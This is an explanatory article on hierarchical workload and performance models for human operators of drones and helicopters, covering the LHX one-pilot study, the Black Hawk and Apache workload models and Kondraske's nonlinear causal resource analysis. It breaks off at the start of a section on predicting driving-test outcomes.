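# Hierarchical performance models of human operators: finding what limits control of autonomous systems

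## Supervisory control and the idea of a limiting resource

A hierarchical performance model estimates whether a person can do a job, ideally before anyone builds the equipment for it. An analyst breaks the job into smaller parts, estimates how much each part demands of the person, and looks for the point where the combined demands exceed what the person can give. Engineers have used such models since the 1980s, mostly in aviation, to work out how many people a helicopter cockpit needs, how many drones one person can direct, and when an operator is close to overload.

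A resource is anything the operator has in limited supply, such as visual attention, working memory (what a person can hold in mind while using it), or time. Demand is the amount of a resource that a task needs at a given moment, and capacity is the amount that a particular operator can supply. The limiting resource is the one whose shortage limits performance on the whole job, so a pilot with no visual attention left can't do more by having a free hand.

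### What the supervisor of a drone does

Someone who steers a model aeroplane with two sticks controls it manually. In supervisory control, the operator sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in defining supervisory control as intermittent interaction with a computer that takes the operator's commands and returns feedback from the vehicle. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) Because the interaction is intermittent, the operator has time left over, and every plan to give one person several drones relies on that time.

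Sheridan also divided the supervisor's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists them in their usual order: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. How much the operator has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were. So the demands of supervising the same drone can differ greatly between operators, or from day to day for one operator.

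Cummings and colleagues describe drone operation as a set of nested control loops, each a repeated cycle of checking what the vehicle is doing and correcting it. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop is navigation, which covers following a route, arriving on time and staying out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission and payload management, which means watching the sensors, working out what they show and deciding what to do about it. Operators also monitor the health of the aircraft's systems alongside all of these loops, and this is the first task they neglect when busy.

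The outer loops depend on the inner ones. If the aircraft stalls, it can't collect images. An operator who has to fly by hand therefore gives most of their attention to the innermost loop and divides the rest between navigation and the mission. Cummings and colleagues link many crashes of the Predator, a US military drone with a crew of two, to operators who got these priorities wrong.

Automation has taken over the control loops starting with the innermost. Autopilots handle stable flight, and no serious proposal for one person to direct many drones has that person flying them by hand. Software also handles much of navigation, following a route that a person has set or approved. The 2007 paper reviews an experiment with Tomahawk cruise missiles in which automation ran both inner loops and people dealt only with the mission. The paper also claimed that the judgement needed in the outermost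 loop could not, in general, be automated. That claim is much less convincing today, but the loops still help identify which decisions a given system leaves to a person.

Handing a control loop to automation also gives the operator new tasks. According to *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017), operators must monitor the automation, manage it, and find out what went wrong when it behaves unexpectedly. An analyst who only deletes the automated tasks from the task list will therefore underestimate the operator's workload.

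### Skills, rules and knowledge

Three levels of human performance, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983, help explain why automation started with the inner control loops. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised and needs almost no conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure fits, and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works. Rasmussen illustrated the difficulty of moving up to that level with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators kept looking for the right procedure although none existed for what was happening. Hand-flying a drone relies largely on skill, and managing its mission largely on knowledge. Cummings, in remarks published by the US National Academies, argued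 that skills are fairly easy to automate if the sensors are good, and that automation becomes harder through rules and knowledge to expertise, a fourth level, especially where uncertainty is high. The operator's work becomes harder to model as a result, because automation removes the quick, regular tasks first and leaves those whose duration is hardest to predict.

### Breaking the job down

The usual tool for the breakdown is hierarchical task analysis, which British psychologists developed in the 1960s to train workers in the steel and petrochemical industries. Annett (2003), one of its originators, explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the analyst starts from goals rather than a list of actions because people reach the same goal by different routes. Each goal splits into subgoals. The basic unit, an operation, consists of a goal, the input that triggers it, the action, and the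 feedback that shows the goal has been reached. A plan states whether operations are done in a fixed sequence, by a choice ("if x, do this"), or in parallel. Overload comes from parallel operations, which Annett calls time-sharing. The analyst stops splitting goals when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost is acceptably small. The resulting task hierarchy maps the job from the mission down to single tasks, but it doesn't estimate whether anybody can do them all.

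Performance models add that estimate. They differ a good deal in detail but share four steps, illustrated here with an invented example in which one operator supervises two drones searching a coastline for a missing boat.

The first step is to break the job into levels. The mission, finding the boat, is at the top. The mission is divided into two functions, searching the video and keeping the drones on a safe route. These functions are divided into three tasks: watching drone A's video, watching drone B's video, and rerouting a drone around bad weather.

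In the second step, the analyst assigns a demand to each of these lowest-level tasks. Here the analyst scores demand on two resources, visual attention and decision-making, and assumes the operator has a capacity of 10 for each.

| Task | Visual attention | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Watch drone A's video | 4 | 2 |
| Watch drone B's video | 4 | 2 |
| Reroute a drone | 4 | 6 |
| All three at once | 12 | 10 |

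The third step combines the demands of tasks that overlap in time. Watching both videos takes 8 units of visual attention and 4 of decision-making. When bad weather forces the operator to reroute a drone as well, the totals rise to 12 and 10.

The last step is to compare each total with capacity. Visual attention is over its limit, so it is the limiting resource, and the model predicts that the operator will miss something. Reducing the demand on one resource often makes another the limiting one. Suppose a designer replaces the weather map with a spoken report, which cuts the visual demand of rerouting from 4 to 1. The visual total drops to 9, and decision-making, still at its capacity of 10, becomes the limiting resource.

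The third step is the contentious one. The National Academies' *Quantitative Modeling of Human Performance* gives the example of a submarine commander who has to navigate, control the boat and detect threats, which compete for attention at various times. The report leaves open whether modellers can combine separate models of each task or have to model the job as a whole. Plain addition, as in the table, assumes that tasks do not affect one another, but multiple resource theory holds that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource.

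Comparing demand with capacity gives the operator's workload, but the modeller still needs an overload threshold, a value above which performance should suffer. The threshold of 10 in the example is an assumption. Hooey and colleagues report broad agreement that overload is real, but no settled, objective way to determine where it begins.

### Too many events, or too much at once

Operators can fall behind because of a task limit or a cognitive limit. A task limit is a shortage of time, when events arrive faster than anyone could handle them, even if each one is easy. A cognitive limit is a shortage of attention, memory or decision speed. It can occur in a job that is quiet nearly all day if one difficult minute demands more of these than the operator has. In the coastline search, the operator reaches a cognitive limit whenever the weather worsens, however rarely that happens.

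Limits on attention and time are connected, because a person whose attention is stretched decides more slowly. But they call for different remedies. Adding a second operator helps when there are too many events, but it helps much less when one person has to make a decision in ten seconds.

### The simplest test of keeping pace

An operator keeps pace with a system, in the most basic sense, if tasks do not arrive faster than the operator can finish them. The test takes one line:

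utilisation = arrival rate × average time per task, and it must be below 1.

Utilisation is the fraction of time the operator is busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also calls it percent busy time, and relates it to fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle. Suppose each drone needs a decision every three minutes on average, and each decision takes one minute. Two drones give a utilisation of 2/3, which the operator can sustain. Three drones give exactly 1, which the operator can't sustain because there is no slack to recover from a delay. Above 1, the backlog grows until the operator starts dropping tasks.

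Passing the test is therefore necessary, but a NASA study shows that it is far from sufficient. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled one remote pilot who makes the radio calls for a fleet of air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. They took call lengths from recordings of pilots in a simulator, simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size to find how often calls came due, and put the results into a standard queueing model.

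| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait before a call starts | Longest queue in a run (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 0.55 | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 12 | 0.80 | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

All three fleets pass, but the average wait grows much faster than the fleet. In this model, it equals the average time per task multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. At a utilisation of 0.5, the average wait is as long as the average task. At 0.8 it is four times as long, and at 0.9 nine times. Even a one-minute wait may be too long for an aircraft about to enter controlled airspace.

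The exact waits are open to some doubt. The model assumes that call lengths have a standard deviation as large as their mean, but the recorded calls with 12 aircraft averaged 13.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.9. For tasks that regular, queueing theory gives roughly half the wait. The model also assumes that switching from one call to the next takes no time, which Saephan and Sadler themselves call unrealistic for a human pilot. This assumption can shorten the predicted waits considerably. With 12 aircraft, three seconds of reorientation per call would raise utilisation from 0.80 to about 0.98, and four seconds would raise it above 1.

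The pilots in the simulator had a harder time than a utilisation of 0.80 suggests. Those with 12 aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale. Pilots commonly used the wrong callsign or frequency, even with four aircraft, although by the calculation they were then free more than two thirds of the time. This is surely partly because the calculation covers only radio calls. But utilisation also measures only how long people are busy, not how well they work, so an operator who approved every request without reading it would score well.

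The time per task also varies. The NASA pilots' calls got slightly shorter as the fleet grew, and over longer periods alertness can change the time per task too. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of mathematical work, covers models in which a worker's speed depends on how busy they have recently been, motivated by air traffic control and nuclear plant monitoring. In such a system the two numbers in the test are not independent, so an analyst cannot safely assume that the time per task measured at one pace of work will hold at another.

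Designers have tried to allow for this by setting the limit on utilisation below 1. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which operators of several drones did worse when they were busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time. By that standard, their pilot should have between 6 and 10 aircraft. They are unsure whether the range applies to this kind of work, and suggest that the best utilisation may depend heavily on the application.

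## The LHX helicopter: could one pilot do the work of two?

A pilot flying an attack helicopter below treetop height is busy every second, so utilisation can't determine how many people the aircraft needs. The danger is having too much to do at once. The US Army faced this problem in 1983, when it was planning a light scout and attack helicopter called the LHX. It wanted one pilot to fly the aircraft, find targets, fire at them and keep other units informed by radio. The existing helicopters closest to that job, the AH-64 Apache and the OH-58D, each needed a crew of two.

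A one-seat LHX was expected to be about 15% lighter and to need fewer trained pilots, but it was feasible only if automation could do the second person's work. In July 1983 the Army's aviation command gave its research institute until 1 September to find out whether it could. A team under Jack McCracken worked out a first answer by hand in six weeks. McCracken then turned the analysis into a computer model with Theodore Aldrich and Walker Craddock of the contractor Anacapa Sciences, and they reported on it in October 1984. *Light Helicopter Family Trade-Off Analysis* (Hickman, Armstrong and Clesk, 1985) reprints that report as part of the Army's wider study of the LHX cockpit.

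### How the model worked

Aldrich, Craddock and McCracken started with 12 missions that the Army expected the LHX to fly, such as attacking tanks or scouting. They divided each mission into phases and each phase into segments, then kept the 29 segments where overload looked most likely or most dangerous, such as "evade radar lock-on" and "holding checks". Because of this selection, their results describe the hardest parts of a mission rather than an average flight.

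The 29 segments contain 58 functions, each made up of tasks. The team wrote each task as a verb and an object, such as "align reticle" or "check clearance". The functions fall into three groups: flight control, support (navigation, radio calls, system checks) and mission (finding and attacking targets). The modelled pilot always has one flight-control function in progress and at most one from each of the other groups, so the pilot never does more than three tasks at once.

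The team then rated how much each task demands of four resources, which it called workload components: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (controlling movement, mostly of the hands). For each task the analysts wrote a few words about the demand and looked for the closest description on a scale. The scales, slightly shortened, were these:

| Rating | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Psychomotor |
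|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor, scan | Detect a sound | Respond automatically | Press a button or switch |
| 2 | Detect movement or change | Detect a change in a sound | Recognise a signal | Turn a dial |
| 3 | Follow, track | Understand a message | Choose between alternatives | Speak in a set format |
| 4 | Align, aim | Tell sounds apart by pattern | Encode, decode, recall | Adjust continuously (flight or sensor controls) |
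| 5 | Tell symbols or words apart | – | Form a plan | Handle objects, such as maps |
| 6 | Judge by several visual features | – | Weigh several aspects | Write |
| 7 | Read or decode text | – | Estimate, calculate | Type on a keyboard |

The analysts also estimated each task's length to the nearest half second, largely from earlier studies of the OH-58D and AH-64. The computer laid the tasks out in order and added up each component's ratings for every half second. The team judged 7 to be the most a person could handle in one component and counted any total of 8 or more as an overload.

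In one segment, for example, the helicopter hides behind trees before attacking another aircraft. The pilot climbs until the sensor clears the trees while also steering the sight onto the target. Each task rates 4 on the psychomotor scale, for a total of 8, which is an overload. The model also records the equipment involved, here the flight controls and the sight controls, so a designer can see what to automate.

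Several of the model's assumptions favour the lone pilot. No equipment fails, smoke and fog never block the view, and the enemy uses no countermeasures. The analysts moved support work to quieter moments where they could. If a function didn't fit into a segment, they made the segment longer, so the modelled pilot never runs out of time. The model can therefore detect overload from simultaneous tasks, but not from too many events in the time available. This gap is serious because Hickman and colleagues expected a single pilot to become overloaded mainly when the battle set the pace.

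### One person or two

Without automation, the single pilot was overloaded at some point in all 29 segments. Adding a second person cleared 14 of them.

| Without automation | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with any overload | 29 | 15 |
| Overload conditions | 263 | 43 |
| Visual overloads | 79 | 24 |
| Auditory overloads | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive overloads | 54 | 17 |
| Psychomotor overloads | 205 | 15 |

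An overload condition is a particular combination of tasks that overloads at least one component, however long it lasts. A single condition can overload several components, so the last four rows add up to more than 263 and 43.

Two people were certain to do better than one in this comparison. The team modeled the two-person crew by giving flight control to the pilot and nearly everything else to the copilot, and splitting a fixed list of tasks can't give either person more total work than one pilot had alone. Two people also have to coordinate, but the only function the team reports adding was "Standby", for when the copilot has nothing to do. The useful results are therefore the size of the gap between the one-person and two-person crews and where it comes from.

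Most of the overload comes from flying. Flight control usually rates a 4 on the psychomotor scale, so any other task that rates 4 or more for the hands causes an overload. Nearly all of these overloads disappear once the person steering the sight no longer has to fly. The copilot, who now handles the sight, the radio and the map, accounts for 40 of the 43 remaining overload conditions.

Some of the other results look odd. The model predicted no auditory overloads, yet Hickman and colleagues warned that on many missions communication alone threatened to overload the pilot. The auditory scale stops at 4, so a total of 8 requires two tasks at the top of the scale, or three just below it, in the same half second. The model also predicted that the single pilot would be overloaded for 68% of the time during holding checks, which are equipment checks made while hovering behind cover, but for only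 2% of the time while evading a radar lock. Time spent overloaded doesn't measure danger, but few pilots would probably call holding checks the more demanding task.

The counts also depended on the size of the time step. In the first analysis, which the team did by hand in ten-second steps with almost the same ratings, a second person cleared only 7 segments instead of 14. The hand method added together each function's peak demand within the ten seconds, even if the peaks came several seconds apart, which probably explains much of the difference.

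### What automation left over

The team next asked how much automation it would take to eliminate the single pilot's overloads. For each segment, they found the equipment involved in the most overloads, imagined an automated version, rated the affected tasks again and checked the totals before moving on to the next piece of equipment. They considered 28 automation options, such as a hover hold that keeps the aircraft still without the pilot's hands on the controls. Flight control and target acquisition mattered most, since they accounted for 74% of the links between overloads and equipment.

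With every useful option in place, overloads remained in two segments. Hickman and colleagues describe these in their main text as air-to-ground target engagement and reconnaissance, while their abstract gives air-to-air combat and reconnaissance as examples. In the reprinted workload study, the two segments are bomb damage assessment and the holding checks, which are less central to the aircraft's job than those descriptions suggest. During bomb damage assessment, the pilot hovers for about 15 seconds while estimating what share of the targets is out of action. Estimating rates 7 on the cognitive scale, so even the lightest extra thought, such as monitoring the hover hold, brings the total to 8. For the holding checks, the team noted that the pilot could do the two checks causing the overload at an easier moment.

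In the model, one pilot could almost manage a fully automated LHX. The advice was still to start with two pilots until the key technologies had matured and simulations had shown that one person could cope. The best reason was that full automation was not available. The Army's draft requirement for the LHX left out several of the options the model had assumed, and a preliminary check suggested that overloads would remain in several critical segments and might increase.

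Hickman and colleagues also had evidence from four pilots who flew the single-pilot mission in a simulator with a helmet-mounted display. While the pilots were guiding a missile to a tank, other enemy weapons repeatedly shot them down, and several times a spoken command failed to fire the weapon. In separate combat modelling, the two-seat version was about 25% more likely to survive, because one crew member could take over from the other. They also cite naval accident rates, such as 1.52 for the two-seat A-6 against 2.66 for the single-seat A-7, though the two aircraft had different missions. The second seat would add an estimated 600 to 750 pounds. If the Army built a one-seat aircraft and it didn't work, the whole programme would have to stop for a redesign, but if a second seat proved unnecessary, its space could hold fuel. That argument seems stronger than the overload counts. The LHX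 eventually became the two-seat RAH-66 Comanche, which the Army cancelled in 2004.

### Adding up ranks

The arithmetic behind the counts has a basic flaw, because it adds ratings as if they were quantities. The 1984 ratings are ordinal, so they rank the tasks but don't measure the distances between them. Turning a dial ranks above pressing a button, and flying ranks above both, but nothing shows that flying takes twice the effort of turning a dial. If the analysts had labelled the fourth step 3.9 instead of 4 in the air-to-air example, the order of the tasks would be the same, but the total would be 7.8 and there would be no overload.

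Anacapa's researchers addressed this problem in their model of the UH-60 Black Hawk, a transport helicopter. *Task Analysis of the UH-60 Mission* (Bierbaum, Szabo and Aldrich, 1989) replaced the ranks with interval scales, on which equal differences are meant to represent equal steps in workload. The researchers paired the seven descriptions on each scale in all 21 possible ways and asked 20 instructor pilots which description in each pair meant more work. How often the pilots chose a description determined its value. The researchers also used a scale for kinaesthetic demand (feeling the position and movement of a control), with values from a postal survey of 22 human factors specialists, and a second visual scale for flying with night-vision goggles.

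The new values changed more than the spacing. Some tasks moved from one end of a scale to the other:

| Demand | 1984 rank | 1989 value |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking (psychomotor) | 3 | 1.0 |
| Turning a dial or rotary switch (psychomotor) | 2 | 5.8 |
| Flying or steering a sensor (psychomotor) | 4 | 2.6 |
| Scanning or monitoring (visual) | 1 | 7.0 |
| Reading (visual) | 7 | 5.9 |

The wording of the descriptions also changed a little, so the comparison isn't perfect. On the new scales, the score for climbing while steering the sight drops to 5.2, well below an overload, and the score for turning a dial while flying rises from 6 to 8.4. Since 205 of the single pilot's 338 overloads were psychomotor, the LHX counts could be very different on the 1989 scales.

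Even interval scales don't quite justify addition, because they have no true zero. In Celsius, for example, the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A later Apache model includes a pilot who controls the aircraft, glances outside and speaks, for a cognitive total of 1.0 + 1.0 + 5.3 = 7.3, just under the threshold of 8. Adding 1 to every value on the scale preserves all the intervals and raises the top of the scale to 8 and the threshold to 9. But the total for the three tasks rises by 3, to 10.3, so the same pilot is now overloaded. Whether several easy tasks at once count as overload therefore depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

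### A Black Hawk pilot at 130.5 seconds

The refined method follows the same steps as the LHX study. After rating and timing the tasks, the analysts write rules for rebuilding the mission from them. These rules set when each task starts, how long it lasts and how often irregular tasks occur. The computer then runs the rebuilt mission.

For the Black Hawk, Bierbaum and colleagues divided a day of carrying troops and cargo into 9 phases, 34 distinct segments, 48 functions and 138 tasks. In one segment the crew prepares to take off with a load slung underneath the aircraft. The function "load cargo (external)" begins 105 seconds in, once the copilot has finished with the cargo inside the cabin. At 130.5 seconds the pilot is holding the helicopter at the right height, following someone's hand signals, listening to the radio and speaking. The ratings for that half second are:

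| Task | Auditory | Kinaesthetic | Visual | Cognitive | Psychomotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor audio | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Evaluate hand signals | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Control altitude | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Transmit communication | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Total | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 4.8 |

(The original table has 4.6 as the last total, which looks like a slip in the addition and makes no difference.)

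Only the cognitive total passes 8, so cognition is the limiting resource at this moment. In the model, flying and listening count as automatic and score 1.0 each. Recognising a hand signal scores 3.7 and putting a message into words scores 5.3, so those two alone come to 9.0. If the pilot finished with the hand signal before speaking, the total would peak at 7.3.

That is a sensible diagnosis, and a designer or an instructor could act on it, but it doesn't establish that a real pilot would miss the signal. Bierbaum and colleagues set the threshold at 8 because it is higher than the top of any of the scales, which is a reason based on the scales rather than on pilots. With this threshold, no single task, however hard, can overload anyone in the model, although the 1984 team had itself listed one excessively demanding activity as a cause of overload.

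### Testing the predictions

Aldrich and Szabo wrote in *Predicting Operator Workload During System Design* that the predictions "have not been validated". They listed what still needed checking: the ratings, the totals for simultaneous tasks, the task times, the order of tasks and the threshold. By then the Army had already used the predictions in its studies of the LHX crew.

They planned a good test. Pilots would fly short simulated scenarios, half built from tasks with high predicted workload and half from tasks with low. The researchers would compare predictions with performance every half second to see whether performance dropped where the model predicted overload, for example whether the pilot strayed from the required airspeed. They also wanted pilots' own workload ratings, but warned that ratings given afterwards tend to reflect the average over a task and so can't show the workload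 at a particular moment.

Hamilton and Bierbaum (1992), in *Operator Workload Predictions for the Revised AH-64A Workload Prediction Model*, describe the validation study that later work relies on. In that study, Iavecchia, Linton, Bittner and Byers (1989) had pilots fly a typical Black Hawk mission in a simulator and rate their overall workload in each segment from 0 to 100. Iavecchia and colleagues then added up the model's predictions over all the components and over time to get one number for each crew member in each segment. The correlations between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.82 to 0.95.

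Those high correlations are evidence that the method can tell a demanding segment from an easy one, which may be nearly all a designer needs to compare two cockpits. But they don't test the overload threshold. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlations unchanged but greatly increase the number of overloads. Adding up the predictions over a whole segment also smooths out the half-second peaks that are counted as overloads.

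Hamilton and Bierbaum used the same data to derive a formula that converts the model's output to the pilots' 0 to 100 scale. It multiplies the average of the five components over a segment by 14.5 and adds about 7.5. A segment with one component at 8 throughout and the other four at zero would score only about 31 out of 100, although the model would count it as one continuous overload, so the two measures capture different things. Hamilton and Bierbaum pointed out that nobody had determined where on the pilots' scale overload begins, and they called the formula the only empirical link between the model's predictions and published workload ratings. In another review for the Army, *Operator Workload* (1989), Lysaght, Hill and colleagues also saw considerable progress in tools that predict workload without an operator present, but concluded that "much remains to be done".

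By 1992 the method had a name, Task Analysis/Workload, and its own software. It still kept a separate total for each component, so it could not show looking at a map interfering with listening to the radio. Hamilton and Bierbaum thought that such interactions probably do occur, but that nobody had defined them well enough to model. They did correct other weaknesses. For instance, experience with earlier models had shown that a realistic simulation needs at least two kinds of conversation between crew members: frequent easy remarks and occasional demanding exchanges, such as passing on a target's coordinates. IMPRINT, a later Army program, uses similar workload ratings.

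Hamilton and Bierbaum's revised 1992 model of the Apache predicted no excessive workload for either crew member in good conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the 1984 LHX analysis, which predicted 43 overload conditions with two people aboard and assumed that an LHX without automation would have equipment roughly like that of the Apache and the OH-58D. The Apache crew did no reconnaissance and could use the hover hold, but Hamilton and Bierbaum had also changed the scales and reorganised many of the functions. It's therefore impossible to tell how much of the drop from 43 to zero reflects an easier job and how much reflects these changes to the model.

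## Kondraske's resource model: predicting performance from the scarcest ability

The Army's workload models assume every pilot has the same limits, but a job that overloads one operator may leave another with spare capacity. George Kondraske, a bioengineer at the University of Texas at Arlington, has argued since the late 1980s that analysts should measure each person's abilities and compare them directly with what the task requires.

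Kondraske calls the underlying theory General Systems Performance Theory and intends it for any system, human or artificial. The Elemental Resource Model applies it to people. Nonlinear causal resource analysis (NCRA) turns the measurements into predictions. Most of the tests concern NCRA.

### Thresholds instead of sums

The theory describes a system by its performance resources, such as speed, accuracy, strength or endurance. Kondraske (2011), in *Frameworks for Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, says each resource must be measured on a scale that runs from zero to some finite amount, where a larger number always means more of something useful. Accuracy therefore counts as a resource but error doesn't, and an analyst has to convert a reaction time into a speed.

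A person succeeds at a task if:

capacity 1 ≥ demand 1, and capacity 2 ≥ demand 2, and so on for every resource the task uses.

If a single comparison fails, the person fails the task, however well the others come out.

Dillon, Kondraske and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Theory Based Outcome Measurement in Engineering Education and Training*, explain this with the performance envelope, a concept from aviation. An aircraft's speed, altitude and range define what it can do. A person's capacities likewise enclose a region, and each task is a point inside or outside it. If the point is outside, the capacities that are too small for the task are the limiting resources. In their example, three engineering students face the same design task. Two can't do it, but they lack different skills, so they need different teaching.

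Kondraske's favourite comparison is with chemistry. Making one molecule of sucrose takes 12 molecules of carbon dioxide and 11 of water. Doubling only the carbon dioxide produces no more sucrose, because the water runs out.

This rule avoids the main flaw in the LHX arithmetic, which was adding ranks. It compares memory only with memory and speed only with speed, so the spacing of the steps on each scale doesn't matter. If an analyst relabels the memory scale, the capacity and the demand change together, and the result stays the same.

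When there is no particular task to compare with, as when an employer wants a general ranking of applicants, Kondraske multiplies the capacities together, which gives the volume of the envelope. Kondraske and DiSalvi (2023), in *Composite Measures of Academic Performance*, imagine a student who scores 60 out of 100 in each of five subjects. The average is 60%, but multiplying the five scores gives about 8%, which they suggest is closer to the student's capacity for work that needs all five subjects, such as engineering.

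The 8% is hard to take literally as the share of tasks the student can do, because that assumes task demands are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are unrelated across subjects. If tasks that are hard in one subject tend to be hard in the rest, the share is higher. Dillon and colleagues admit that independence "will not always be a perfect assumption". Multiplying also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is what Kondraske objects to in averages. For example, scores of 90 and 40 give the same product as 60 and 60. For a known task, Dillon and colleagues compare each capacity separately, and NCRA does the same.

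The Elemental Resource Model lists the capacities. Kondraske holds that a limited set of basic elements underlies all human performance, much as chemical elements make up all substances. The lowest level of the hierarchy contains capacities such as how much torque a joint can produce and how fast and how far it can move. Whole tasks such as walking or driving are higher up, and a military unit's mission is higher still.

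Thresholds also link the levels, in a relationship that Kondraske's *General systems performance theory and its application to understanding complex system performance* (2011) calls "threshold-based (and not correlation-based)". Grip strength, for example, helps a rock climber only up to the amount the climb requires. Among climbers who all have enough grip strength, it might therefore show no correlation with success, although nobody could do the climb without it.

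The theory treats resources the same whether they come from the soldier or the equipment, so automation would count as extra capacity in the model. The new tasks that automation brings would have to be counted separately as added demand.

### From measurements to a prediction

The rule needs a number for each demand, and nobody can determine those numbers from the task alone. NCRA, which goes back at least to a 1992 master's thesis by P. Vasta at Kondraske's university, infers them from people who have done the task. If someone reached a given level of performance, their capacities must have been enough for it. For each capacity, the smallest value among all the people who reached that level is the best available estimate of what the level requires.

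In an invented example, six operators each take three short tests, then supervise several search drones in a simulator, with ten boats to find.

| Operator | Images scanned per minute | Items held in memory | Decisions per minute | Boats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 18 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 24 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| F | 28 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

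The analyst first plots each capacity against performance, with boats found along the bottom and the capacity up the side. The next step is to trace the lower edge of the points. For memory, the lowest value among everyone who found at least four boats is 3 items (operator B). Among those who found at least six it is 4 (operator D), and among those who found eight it is 5 (operator E). These values form the demand curve for memory. The other two capacities get curves in the same way:

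| To find at least | Images per minute | Items in memory | Decisions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 boats | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 boats | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 boats | 20 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a new operator scans 26 images a minute, holds 4 items in memory and makes 8 decisions a minute. The analyst reads off the performance that each capacity would permit. Scanning speed and decision speed are each enough for eight boats, but memory is enough for only six. The prediction is the lowest of the three, six boats, and memory is the limiting resource. A display that stored one item for the operator would raise the prediction to eight, but training the operator to decide faster would not change it.

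An ordinary linear regression, fitted to the same six people, gives a different kind of answer:

boats found = 0.086 × images + 0.65 × memory + 0.63 × decisions − 2.6

The regression matches all six scores to within 0.3 of a boat. For the new operator it predicts 7.3 boats, because fast scanning and deciding make up for a poor memory. Raising decision speed from 8 to 10 decisions a minute increases the regression's prediction to 8.5, but NCRA's stays at six. The two methods differ most in extreme cases. If the new operator could hold only one item in memory, the regression would still predict 5.3 boats. NCRA would predict fewer than four, since nobody who could hold fewer than three items found that many.

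NCRA's prediction seems more sensible for the operator with almost no memory, but people can often work around a weakness, for example by writing down what they would otherwise forget. NCRA allows for this to some extent, because anyone who does well with a poor memory and a notepad lowers the memory requirement. But the curve then shows what the job requires of people who take notes, and that requirement is too low for everyone else.

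The example also shows that NCRA's fit to the people it was built on is weak evidence that it can predict other people's scores. NCRA gets the scores of the original six operators exactly right. But when the curves are redrawn from five of the operators and used to predict the sixth operator's score, the prediction is too low in all six cases.

This procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Hoggarth (2011) uses it in *Prediction of Driving Ability in Healthy Older Adults* to estimate how well a model would perform on new people from the same population. Six operators is a very small group, but the cause of the failure applies to groups of any size. Each person's point lies on or above every curve, so a strictly drawn boundary can easily underestimate somebody new but never anyone whose data helped to draw it.

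### Walking, stairs and surgery

*Performance prediction and limiting resource identification with nonlinear causal resource analysis* (Kondraske, Johnston and colleagues, 1997) reports an early test in which 30 people walked, climbed stairs and negotiated an obstacle course. Expert raters scored each person by marking a point on a line. NCRA's predictions correlated with the experts' scores at 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96 for the three tasks.

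These figures are very high, but they are weaker evidence if the boundaries were set using the same 30 people, because the method would then have guaranteed some of the agreement, as it did for the six drone operators. Walking may also suit the minimum rule unusually well, since nothing obvious can substitute for a leg that can't bear weight.

In *Assessment of basic human performance resources predicts the performance of virtual ureterorenoscopy*, Johnson, Kondraske and colleagues (2004) gave 18 medical students 13 tests of basic abilities, then had experts rate them on a virtual-reality simulator of a procedure that passes a scope up to the kidney. They built an NCRA model from these students' results and used it to predict the ratings of a separate group of 14. Nine of the 14 predictions came within 10% of the experts' rating. Of the other five, two were too high and three too low. The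 average error was 8.0%, slightly more than the 7.2% by which two expert raters differed.

This is the best evidence for the method, because the model was tested on people whose data weren't used to build it. But the test included only 14 students, and how impressive an 8% error is depends on how much their scores differed. If most scored within a few points of the average, predicting the average for everyone would have worked about as well.

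The three low predictions deserve more attention than the two high ones. A high prediction is easy to explain, since the student may have lacked something that none of the 13 tests measured. But a low prediction means that a student did better than their scarcest capacity should have allowed. Either the measurements were inaccurate, or 18 students were too few to show how little of that capacity the procedure requires.

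### Predicting who will pass a driving test

The largest tests come from Christchurch in New Zealand, where researchers wanted to predict whether people with brain disorders could still drive safely. Patients used a screen, steering wheel and pedals to take computerised tests of reaction speed, steering accuracy, attention and planning. They then drove on public roads for about 45 minutes with an occupational therapist and a driving instructor, who didn't know the computer results and decided whether each patient passed. The researchers compared NCRA with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome and, like linear regression, lets strengths offset weaknesses.

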